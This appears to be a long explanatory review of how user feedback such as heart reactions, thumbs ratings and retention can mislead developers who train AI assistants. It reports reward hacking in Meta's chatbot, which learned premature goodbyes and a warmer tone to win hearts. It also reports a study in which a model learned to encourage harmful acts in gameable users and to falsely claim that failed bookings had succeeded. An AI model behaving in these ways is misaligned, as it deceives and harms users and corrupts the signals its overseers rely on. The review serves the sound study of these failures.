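Giving an agent the same score every time it asks a question produces poor results, whatever the score is. The table shows three hypothetical tasks, where success earns +1 and failure −1. Its last column scores a question by how the task eventually turns out, minus 0.1 for the interruption.

| Task | Success without asking | Success after asking | Value of editing at once | Value of asking first |
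|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous | 60% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Clear but hard | 30% | 30% | −0.4 | −0.5 |

If every question scores 0, the agent asks only on the hard task, where the answer doesn't help. If every question counts as a failure, the agent never asks and gets 40% of ambiguous requests wrong instead of 10%. When the score depends on the eventual result, the agent asks only when the request is ambiguous.

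The agent still attempts the hard task and fails 70% of the time, when the user might rather hear that it probably can't do it. If an honest refusal scored −0.2, the agent would decline any task with less than a 40% chance of success. But the right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. A botched attempt to rename a variable wastes a minute, while a botched database migration can destroy a company's records, so with one fixed score for refusing, the agent will refuse tasks like the first too often or tasks like the second too rarely.

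## Prompting a reaction at a favourable moment

Composer asked too many questions because asking one could not reduce its reward. Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, and it learned to ask fewer questions and say goodbye more often because users tended to give hearts to messages that closed a conversation.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation,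 and people who enjoy the chatbot presumably react more and return more.

Meta trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart, counting messages that got no reaction as negative examples. Hearts are so rare that Meta raised their share of this data to 10%. It then trained three versions of a chatbot from the same starting model. It rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, which it scored with reward models fitted to expert annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

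| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions, compared with baseline | – | about half | about half |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

Per million prompts, the moderate version drew roughly 100 extra hearts and the aggressive version roughly 280, on top of about 1,000. Meta's 95% confidence intervals for the increase run from 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The moderate version's gain might be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation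 for the aggressive version's gain.

Meta describes the drop in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but scores of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentages mean little. If Meta didn't rescale the scores, the formula behind them implies that a gap of 0.25 would lead annotators to prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but the annotators had to judge whatever answers Meta gave them, so the timing of a goodbye could not affect whether they responded.

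### How the goodbyes spread

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. This is probably because a goodbye tends to come when the user has what they wanted, has just said thank you and has a moment to spare. That makes it a good time to ask for a reaction, whether or not the goodbye itself causes one.

The reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation, so in principle it could have learned that goodbyes get hearts only when the user is leaving. But the older chatbot seldom said "bye", and presumably seldom at the wrong time, so the data would have contained few examples of a goodbye that annoyed someone.

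During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and Meta updated it towards the answer with the highest score. Answers that ended in a goodbye had an advantage. Over about 10,000 rounds, goodbyes became more common, even where they made no sense. In one of Meta's examples, a user says hello and the high-scoring reply is that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and the aggressive version says goodbye repeatedly.

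Meta found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. However, in the moderate version the share of messages with "bye" had already nearly tripled, and follow-up questions had fallen by half. Someone reading transcripts would notice a goodbye in reply to a greeting, but could easily miss one that comes a question too early, because it seems polite.

Premature goodbyes could also have inflated the test result, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose users leave one heart for every 100 conversations, and each conversation contains ten messages from the chatbot. The rate is then 0.1%. If the chatbot instead wraps up after eight messages and users leave as many hearts as before, the rate rises by a quarter, to 0.125%. Meta reports neither conversation length nor hearts per user, so shorter conversations might explain much of the 28% or none of it.

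### Goodbyes or a warmer tone?

The word "bye" accounts for little of the increase. In the aggressive version, it appeared in about 2 more messages out of every 100 than in the baseline. If each of those messages received hearts at twice the average rate, the overall rate would rise by about 2%, leaving 26 of the 28 points unexplained. Saying "take care" or leaving out the follow-up question closes a conversation just as well. But for closings to explain the whole increase at that doubled rate, 28 more messages in every 100 would have to become closings. That seems too many, unless shorter conversations contributed.

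The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and an automated sentiment classifier also rated them more positive. Their length barely changed. The largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Meta's researchers think the warmer tone contributed to the increase, and this seems likely.

If users like warm answers better, the tone has changed their judgement, and they would report the same preference in an audit. Meta would have made a chatbot that people prefer, though perhaps a less useful one. A goodbye that reaches a contented user at the right moment changes only the chance that the user responds. But a warm tone could also change that chance. When a chatbot signs off by sending love, a heart is the obvious polite reply, even from someone who thought the answer was mediocre.

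Meta could separate these effects by testing plain and warm versions, each with and without added goodbyes. It would need to count hearts per conversation and ask a random sample of users what they thought of the answers.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Meta therefore suggests using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness and accuracy. But a model that correctly predicts hearts also predicts the ones that goodbyes bring in, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better replies. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a chatbot has learned to raise it.

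Meta proposes to address the goodbyes by rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This should stop the chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. It might do less to prevent answers that are good but leave out a useful question. Meta has not reported testing the proposal.

### Thumbs that skip the question

A second team at Meta found similar problems in a product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. While developing them, the team trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes.

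Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the early clarifying question that came before it. The model that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions.

Suppose 1,000 users make an ambiguous request, and 1% of those who get a right answer press thumbs-up. If the assistant answers at once, it gets 60% right and receives 6 thumbs-up. If it asks a question first, it gets 90% right and receives 9, but users give all of them to the answer and none to the question. A developer who scores each message separately would conclude that questions are worthless and train the assistant to stop asking them. If the developer instead credited the thumbs-up to the whole conversation, asking first would score higher.

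Nie and colleagues score each message separately. They train on fixed pieces of conversation and vary only the next reply, so they do not need to simulate the user. But a question then gets no credit for making a later answer better.

Nie and colleagues also found that users typically press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They connect this to the flattery OpenAI ran into with GPT-4o. Their models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages, so a reply could score well because the user was already happy. The balance of good and bad reactions differed between topics too. Nie and colleagues don't say how large any of these biases were, but their account is useful evidence because it shows that a team with a great deal of data found them serious enough to change its method.

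The team uses two predicted reactions, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user continues, to help rank candidate answers, and the best answers become training examples. It decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

One reason for the change was the failure of version 12. A reward model fitted to user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one fitted to internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day live test, people who used the product at all used it 2.9% less. The team concluded that training had pushed the model beyond the range where the reward model was reliable, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. However, the main component of that reward came from annotators' preferences, so the failure is better evidence against optimising any reward model too hard than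 against using thumbs ratings in particular.

Ranking candidates is milder than direct optimisation, but it isn't safe in itself. The chatbot in the Love study also learned by picking the best of four answers, and it still learned to say goodbye. The later system is probably protected because annotators' preferences get most of the weight and the team limits how much each version can change.

The two remaining reactions, a thumbs-up and another message from the user, may also partly offset each other. A goodbye might earn a thumbs-up but makes another message less likely, while a follow-up question makes another message more likely but might lose the thumbs-up. The two errors don't necessarily cancel, since training on continued conversation rewards a model for keeping people talking after they have what they need.

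Another of the team's experiments may explain why the gibberish conversation continued as it did. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from a reward model so that training could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 steps, because the chat model was imitating the emojis in earlier messages. A chatbot that has said "bye" once may likewise repeat it because the word is already in the conversation, in which case the reward only has to produce the first goodbye.

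### Agents that get more out of their trainers

Meta changed its chatbot's tone and its goodbyes together. Earlier experiments with game-playing agents changed only what the human trainer saw, which makes it easier to tell how much the extra feedback helped.

The study used TAMER, which teaches an agent by reward and punishment. A person watches the agent play Tetris and presses one key after a good placement and another after a bad one. The agent builds a model of these ratings and chooses the placement it predicts the person will rate highest. If the person presses neither key, the agent learns nothing from that placement.

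*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) reports on 51 volunteers who trained agents online for up to a week. All the agents learned in the same way. Sixteen trainers saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 19 also saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each placement. The agent counted as uncertain when the board looked unlike those on which it had already received ratings. Any rating, right or wrong, therefore lowered the uncertainty shown on the graph.

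Li, Hung and colleagues report in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, the original conference paper on the experiment, that the score graph increased feedback by 165% and the uncertainty graph by 390%. Agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty graph received the most feedback but played worst. After training, they cleared an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for agents whose trainers saw no graph and 1,242 for those whose trainers saw the scores. With so few trainers, differences of this size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24 and 0.27), but the experiment does show that the 390% increase in feedback produced no detectable improvement in play.

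The researchers suspected that people were pressing keys to bring the uncertainty bar down. To see whether that could explain the result, they took the ratings from trainers who had seen no graph and added random ratings to some of the placements those trainers had left unrated. When they added ratings to 25% of the unrated placements, the agents played about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. Later in training, once the agents had stopped improving, 50% matched the uncertainty readings better. The simulation shows that a moderate amount of careless feedback would be enough to produce the result, though it can't prove what the trainers were thinking.

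Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that trainers normally give a lot of feedback at first and very little later on. Some of that later silence probably means that the trainer has nothing to say, and an agent that gets a response anyway receives a guess.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues gave one group of trainers an agent that tried to regain their attention by deliberately making worse moves whenever their feedback dropped off. A second group had agents that made worse moves just as much, but on a schedule taken from another trainer's session. A third group had agents that always made the move the agents themselves rated best.

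Across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people who had trained their agents successfully, since a bad move stands out only if the agent usually plays well. In this subset, the ten trainers whose agents reacted to them gave somewhat more feedback than the 16 whose agents always made their best move. This is weak evidence that misbehaving prompts more feedback, because the difference was only marginally significant and the researchers had narrowed the sample after a first analysis found no significant difference. A firmer finding is that, in the full sample, agents that always made their best move learned to play better than either kind of misbehaving agent.

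People react to how well a learner is doing. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) also found that they adapt their teaching when a robot makes errors. But in all these Tetris experiments, the designers built in the behaviour meant to attract feedback, whereas Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye on its own.

### Buyers who keep quiet

Online sellers had reasons to manage their feedback long before chatbots did, and one way to do it is to ask only satisfied customers for reviews. Some of the best data on what ratings leave out comes from the auction site eBay, because researchers can also count the sales that nobody rated.

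*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) studied 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. At the time, buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Dellarocas and Wood used these two-way ratings to estimate what the silent buyers thought. They sorted the auctions into 25 patterns by who commented, what they said and who went first, then worked out which mix of experiences and feedback habits would most likely produce those patterns. They estimated that only 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, while 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

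If those estimates are right and the feedback was honest, about 85% of satisfied buyers left a good rating, while only about 3% of dissatisfied buyers left a neutral or bad one. These figures depend heavily on the statistical model, because nobody asked the buyers who left no feedback whether they were satisfied. The evidence for a risk of retaliation, however, comes from direct counts. Of the 129 buyers who left a negative rating before the seller had commented, 31 (24%) got a negative rating back, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of those who went first with a positive rating. Some of those 31 sellers may have had a genuine complaint, because a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides.

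When a seller had already left a good rating, satisfied buyers were more likely to leave one in return, and mildly dissatisfied buyers were more likely to leave no rating. Sellers could therefore improve their own ratings by rating buyers well first. This is probably the closest human parallel to a chatbot that sends an affectionate message and receives a heart reaction.

Buyers were still withholding negative feedback years later. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), which discusses research by Nosko and Tadelis, covers 44 million US transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them, but 1% led to a formal dispute. So in at least three out of five disputes, a buyer unhappy enough to open a case left no negative feedback. According to the explanation Digitopoly reports, buyers avoid complaining in public because an angry seller might harass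 or even sue them.

These studies show that many people can be unhappy even when ratings are good, but the studies are a poor guide to whether a chatbot's feedback will be mostly positive or negative. Chatbots don't rate their users, so users can give a bad rating without fearing one in return. At Google, most of the engineers' messages that expressed any feeling about an answer were negative.

An eBay seller also has much less to gain. If 85% of satisfied buyers already leave a good rating, a seller who persuaded all the rest would get only 18% more good ratings. At Meta, 99.9% of messages get no heart, which leaves far more room for an increase. The aggressive version's 28% gain came from fewer than 3 additional hearts per 10,000 messages.

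Shoppers who know that sellers chase good reviews can discount a perfect score, but a training program won't discount the hearts unless an engineer builds in a correction. A seller also can't decide when a sale is over. The buyer has to wait for the coins to arrive and look at them, and in these auctions, buyers' feedback typically came three or four days after the seller's. A chatbot can end the conversation at any point, even before the user has tried the recipe or run the code.

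## Which users and topics supply the ratings

The ratings an assistant receives also depend on who uses it and what they talk about. If some users rate responses far more often than others, a developer who trains on the ratings is training mostly on those users' tastes, even when every rating is honest.

### A tenth of the users, two thirds of the ratings

Suppose an assistant has 9,000 conversations with casual users, who rate 1% of them, and 1,000 with enthusiasts, who rate 20%. The developer receives 90 ratings from casual users and 200 from enthusiasts, so a tenth of the conversations supply 69% of the ratings. In general, a group that accounts for a share *w* of conversations and responds *k* times as often as everyone else supplies a share of the ratings equal to

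*wk* / (*wk* + 1 − *w*).

This matters most when the groups want different things. Suppose the developer compares a version that gives plain answers with a chatty one.

| | Plain | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users who approve | 80% | 50% |
| Enthusiasts who approve | 40% | 90% |
| All users who approve | 76% | 54% |
| Approval in the recorded ratings | 52% | 78% |

Within each group, pleased and displeased users are equally likely to leave a rating. The developer would still release the chatty version, which users as a whole like much less.

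The assistant's behaviour can increase the enthusiasts' share further. If chatty answers attract enthusiasts until they account for 2,000 of 10,000 conversations, they supply 400 of 480 ratings. The chatty version's recorded approval then rises from 78% to 83%, although its answers have not changed. The figure would also rise if casual users gave up on the assistant.

An assistant can also steer its existing users towards particular topics, for instance by suggesting what to ask next. Suppose users rate 3% of conversations about recipes and 1% of conversations about DIY, and 90% of the recipe ratings and 60% of the DIY ratings are favourable. With equal numbers of recipe and DIY conversations, 82.5% of all ratings are favourable. If the assistant's suggestions raise the share of recipe conversations to 70%, favourable ratings rise to about 86%, though the assistant has become no better at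 either topic. Training rewards this steering only if a later rating counts towards the message that changed the subject, or if the developer chooses between versions of the assistant by their overall ratings.

In their simulated news recommender, Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the competing programs' incentive to change their audience by rotating them among several copies of the environment, so that a program that changed one audience would soon be serving another. This worked in their small prediction test but not in the recommender.

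### Who rates, and about what

Real ratings come from a minority of users. The roughly 200 ratings that Nam and colleagues counted at Google came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 engineers in the sample rated anything in nine weeks. The sample excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, a cut-off based on the median. The study doesn't compare the engineers who left ratings with those who didn't, so we can't tell whether the two groups wanted different things.

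Feedback also varies by topic, as both of Meta's chatbot teams found. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined an assistant that guides people through recipes and DIY jobs. Ratings averaged 3.44 out of 5 overall and 4.01 for recipes, well above DIY. Users who started a task gave an average of 3.84, compared with 3.05 from those who didn't. Most ratings were close to 1 or 5, which the paper attributes to people responding mainly after a very good or very bad experience. That is plausible, but the ratings alone can't show how many people had a middling experience and didn't leave a rating.

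Hiring annotators to rate the same conversations, instead of relying on volunteers, changes the rating standard as well as the sample. When the researchers sorted ratings into positive and negative, annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61% of the time. The annotators were also stricter, giving an average rating of 2.7.

Some requests may attract praise for reasons a developer would not want to reward. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used an automated toxicity score to compare prompts that led to praise with randomly chosen prompts in two public collections of chat logs. The prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher. Perhaps people who ask for something an assistant usually refuses are especially pleased to get it. If so, training on praise would make the assistant more willing to comply with such requests.

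The topics of rated conversations can also change as an assistant improves. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and they suggest a change in topics as one reason. If better models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer ordinary failures to report, so these troubling conversations make up more of the feedback. The six subject areas where troubling conversations were most common did grow as a share of rated conversations. But troubling conversations also became more common within those areas, so a change in topics can't explain the whole rise.

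### Who is willing to take part

People who agree to help an AI system may already think well of AI. In *Hybrid Panels*, Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 people in Germany through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. In a hybrid panel, people answer surveys repeatedly, and AI models supply or suggest some of the answers. Of those surveyed, 69% said they would probably join a hybrid panel, compared with 83% for an ordinary one.

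Willing respondents averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes towards AI, compared with 3.13 for unwilling ones. They were also more likely to be men and placed themselves further to the right politically, at 4.86 compared with 4.26 on an 11-point scale. The two groups did not detectably differ in education.

A panel made up only of willing people would overstate this sample's average attitude by 0.31 × (3.63 − 3.13), or about 0.16 points. The bias could be larger in the whole population, because everyone in the sample had already signed up to answer surveys for pay. However, Romberg and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and some who said they were willing might never take part. They also did not test whether people who like AI rate its answers more generously, which would matter more for training.

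### Models that treat some users differently

In the example of plain and chatty answers, a model that could tell the groups apart could give casual users plain answers and enthusiasts chatty ones, and 81% of all users would approve. This ordinary personalisation is useful as long as people approve of answers that are good for them.

Williams and colleagues used their simulated users to test what happens when some people approve of answers that harm them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The users talked to the model as a therapist, asked it to make a booking, sought advice about a risky action such as gambling, or asked political questions. After each round, the researchers labeled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and trained the model on those.

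When all the users rewarded harmful answers, the model, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage people to drink, gamble or steal if they seemed to want permission. The researchers got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

They then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The other users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The way the researchers assigned thumbs may have helped the model learn from so few users. Only 6.25% of conversations received a thumbs-up, so if the training program ranked all conversations together, a group with 2% of the conversations could supply up to nearly a third of the thumbs-up.

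At first, each user's profile described their character, and gameable users sounded gullible, so the model could easily identify them. In another experiment, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model still learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. When neither the profiles nor the opening messages distinguished the two groups, the model had to rely on users' replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

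Standard tests missed the problem because most users still got good advice. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's test scores.

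Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking task, where the booking tool always failed and users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. Without the filter, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, but with it, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions named hiding errors as a form of deception.

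In the simulation, talking users out of a booking changed the ratings they gave. The model adapted to its raters but couldn't attract more gameable users, because the researchers set their proportion. In a real product, talking people out of a booking could also affect which feedback the model receives, because someone who never tries to book has no failed booking to complain about.

Later evidence from real users supports this less clearly. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general. Approval was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or judgement in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often because they had come to regret it.

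This comparison includes only conversations that users rated. If users who feel validated tend to leave a rating and uneasy users tend not to, approval would look high even if most users were uneasy. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest from up to 32 options did not make harmful answers much more or less common, so the pattern in the thumbs ratings did not clearly carry over to that model.

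### Finding the careless raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Some people choose carefully, while others click either one to get on with their work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to tell them apart without checking any answers. The two answers come from different models, one better than the other. If attentive users prefer the better model's answer a fraction *μ* of the time, then a user with attentiveness *η* picks it with probability

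1/2 + *η*(*μ* − 1/2).

A user with an *η* of 1 pays full attention, and one with an *η* of 0 chooses at random. When *μ* is 0.74, users with an *η* of 1, 0.5 and 0 pick the better model 74%, 62% and 50% of the time. The method estimates each user's *η* from their past choices and drops the least attentive users.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each compared 50 pairs of answers. They trained one model on all the choices and another on choices from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the same model had written both answers, filtering made no difference, as the formula predicts.

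A reward model stood in for the attentive users, so they all had the same tastes. Real users who carefully choose the weaker model's answers half the time would look the same as users who choose at random. If casual users set the overall preference for plain answers, the method could discard enthusiasts who prefer chatty ones. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts when people ask about different subjects, but that wouldn't help when people disagree about the same subject. The method also doesn't address users who skip ratings, because every simulated user made all 50 choices.

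### Choosing teachers on purpose

A system can also be designed to select its raters. Human judgements are expensive, so it makes sense to ask for the most useful ones. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a system that chooses questions by how much the answers should improve its knowledge. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent finishes an attempt at a task, finds the actions it is least sure about, and asks people about only those.

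Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, let the agent decide when to ask and whom. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants useful research papers. At each step it can either recommend a conference or ask one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. A professor prefers kind *i* to kind *j* with probability

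1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))),

where *u* is how useful each kind really is and *β* is how reliable the professor is. The three professors have a *β* of 0 (pure guesswork), 0.01 and 50 (almost always right).

A program can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable professor. Suppose papers on applications are worth 8, papers on benchmarks 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6, while another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. To choose between them, the program therefore needs to know how much better applications are than benchmarks. A very reliable professor, with a *β* of 50, would prefer applications almost every time in both cases. A professor with a *β* of 1 would prefer them 95%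 of the time if they were worth 8 and 73% if they were worth 6, so the program can estimate the gap from how often this professor makes mistakes.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this task 25 times each. The program that chose which professor to ask learned the most accurate values and earned the highest reward. When a random professor answered instead, the program typically failed to find the best conference. In that condition it also treated the professors as interchangeable, so part of its disadvantage probably came from not accounting for who had answered.

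This program can't increase its reward by choosing a lenient professor, because its reward is the true usefulness of the papers, not the professors' answers. It never observes that usefulness and can only use the answers to estimate it. If the answers were the reward, as ratings are in much of RLHF, a program that could choose its professor would earn the most reward by picking whoever gave the highest marks.

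Freedman and colleagues also assume that all the professors share the same values and differ only in reliability and cost. If professors disagreed about what was useful, the program's choice of professor would affect what it learned to aim for, just as the child in the earlier example could settle on a career by choosing which parent to ask.

### When the chance of being asked is known

A developer can correct for an unrepresentative sample if they know how likely each case was to enter it. Suppose 4,000 of an assistant's 10,000 users thank it, and 95% of them are satisfied. Of the other 6,000, 70% are satisfied, so the overall rate is 80%. The assistant asks for a rating from a random 10% of the users who thanked it and a random 1% of the others, and everyone it asks replies. The developer gets 380 good ratings out of 400 from the first group and 42 out of 60 from the second, for an approval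 rate of 92%. Counting each rating from the first group 10 times and each rating from the second 100 times gives the correct rate of 80%.

If the assistant recorded those chances, the developer can undo the selection. Each rating from the first group stands for 10 users and each rating from the second for 100, which gives

380 × 10 + 42 × 100 = 8,000

satisfied users out of 10,000. This works because a user with a chance *p* of being asked appears in the data a fraction *p* of the time and then counts 1/*p* times, for an average of exactly once. The same weights would correct the comparison of plain and chatty answers, provided the developer could identify the enthusiasts and knew how often they responded.

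If the assistant didn't record its chances of asking each user for a rating, the developer sees 422 good ratings out of 460 and can't tell that the true rate is 80%. Recording the chances doesn't help if the assistant never asks users who haven't thanked it, because weighting the ratings can't make up for a group that gave none.

A reward model can learn from unequal numbers of ratings for different kinds of answer, provided the raters judge as everyone else would. An agent can therefore safely ask about the actions it is least sure of, even though the average of those ratings would probably understate how well it does overall. The danger is that the agent doesn't ask about mistakes it is confident about, so nobody corrects them.

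Weights based on each user's chance of being asked also don't correct for differences in who replies. Everyone replied in the example, but if satisfied users had been twice as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, the same weights would have put approval at 89%, even with a perfect record of whom the assistant had asked.

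## Users who leave

Some users don't answer a request for a rating because they have stopped using the assistant. Unlike users who ignore the rating buttons but may press one later, they give no more feedback of any kind. This includes the actions that developers use in place of ratings, such as copying an answer or rephrasing a question.

*Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that interview the same people for years. These studies lose participants who can't be found, don't answer the phone, refuse or die. Some who miss one interview return for the next. The developer of an assistant usually sees only that an account has become inactive, and can't tell whether the user switched to a rival, finished a project or lost a phone.

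### Who leaves matters more than how many

Suppose a developer gives versions A and B of an assistant to 1,000 people each, and each version satisfies 800. Over the next month, each version loses 100 users. Those who leave A are dissatisfied, while those who leave B are satisfied and have finished what they needed it for. Among the remaining users, 89% are satisfied with A (800 of 900) and 78% with B (700 of 900). A therefore looks 11 points better, even though the two versions are equally good.

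Losing more users from one version than from another does not necessarily bias the comparison. If version A loses 10% of its users and version B loses 40%, but satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave within each version, measured satisfaction is still 80% for both.

Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013), in *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials*, demonstrate both points with medical data. They started with a trial of two kidney cancer treatments in which patients rated their quality of life from 0 to 100. Most patients had dropped out by the last questionnaire, so the researchers filled in the missing answers to create a complete dataset, in which the treatments differed by 7.2 points. They then deleted answers in various patterns.

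When they deleted 41% of one group and 44% of the other, and compared only the patients who were left, the difference shrank to 4.5 points. When they deleted 25% and 51%, a statistical model that used each patient's earlier answers still found 7.2. It could do so because the deletions depended only on information that the model had. (It did less well with the two rates swapped, giving 8.5.)

A separate simulation removed 30% of each group. When patients with a poor quality of life left both groups, a comparison of the remaining patients was accurate. When patients who felt well left the treatment group and patients who felt ill left the control group, this comparison understated the treatment's benefit by 60%, while the model that used earlier answers was still accurate. When departures depended on how patients felt at the time, which nobody had recorded, the comparison understated the benefit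 by 80% and the model understated it by 40%.

### A panel that lost half its members

Heavy attrition can also do surprisingly little damage. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics began interviewing 18,191 Americans every year in 1968, and by 1989 it had kept 49% of them. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) found that the people who left had been worse off from the start. Among male heads of household, leavers had earned an average of $17,011 in the first year, while stayers had earned $21,345. More than half of the leavers had under 12 years of schooling, compared with less than a third of the stayers.

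Yet the panel still resembled the country in 1989. Working male heads of household earned an average of $23,481 in the panel and $22,970 in the Current Population Survey, a gap of about 2%. Even without the panel's adjustment for attrition, the gap was only about 3%.

Most departures had little to do with income, education or anything else the study had measured. Some differences between leavers and stayers were also temporary. A man who had a bad year in 1968 was more likely to leave, but men like him tended to recover, so his absence mattered less two decades later. The panel also gained members as the children of its original families grew up.

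*Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition*, a dissertation on the same panel, raises doubt about studies that explain departures by people's characteristics at the first interview. People may leave because of the events the panel exists to measure, such as a divorce.

The developer of an assistant has more reason to worry about this than the panel's organisers did, because dissatisfaction with an assistant is an obvious reason to stop using it, while poverty is only loosely connected with quitting a survey about income. The developer also has no equivalent of the Current Population Survey to check its data against.

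### What an unhelpful answer does

The most direct field evidence comes from Apple. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled about 14,000 smartphone users who had spoken to a voice assistant during two weeks in August 2021. They had people judge one reply to each user as helpful or unhelpful. They then compared how soon users in the two groups came back, weighting the data so that the groups were alike in device, type of request, speech-recognition errors, earlier activity and time of day.

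An unhelpful reply made users less likely to have returned by a given time. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points at about 24 hours, was statistically significant between 8 and 65 hours, and had faded after about a week. Unhelpful replies were not assigned at random, so the estimate could be off if something unrecorded affected both whether the reply was helpful and whether the user returned. For example, someone idly testing a new phone may ask odd questions and have no reason to come back.

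This effect is a delay more than a departure. For people who left for longer, Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users over six months and measured how typical their requests were, using a score called perplexity. A simple language model, trained on requests about the same subject, estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. If a request has *n* words and the model gives the whole request a probability *P*, its perplexity is

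(1/*P*)^(1/*n*).

A perplexity of 10 means the request was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among ten equally likely words at every step. A plain question about the weather scored 3.3, while one about the next full moon scored 15.7.

The perplexity of new users' requests started 30% higher than that of existing users' requests and gradually fell to the same level. Requests from new users who were active for no more than 30 days had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for new users who stayed for most of the study. In the earlier sample, about 20% of unusual (high-perplexity) requests got an unhelpful reply, compared with 7% of the rest.

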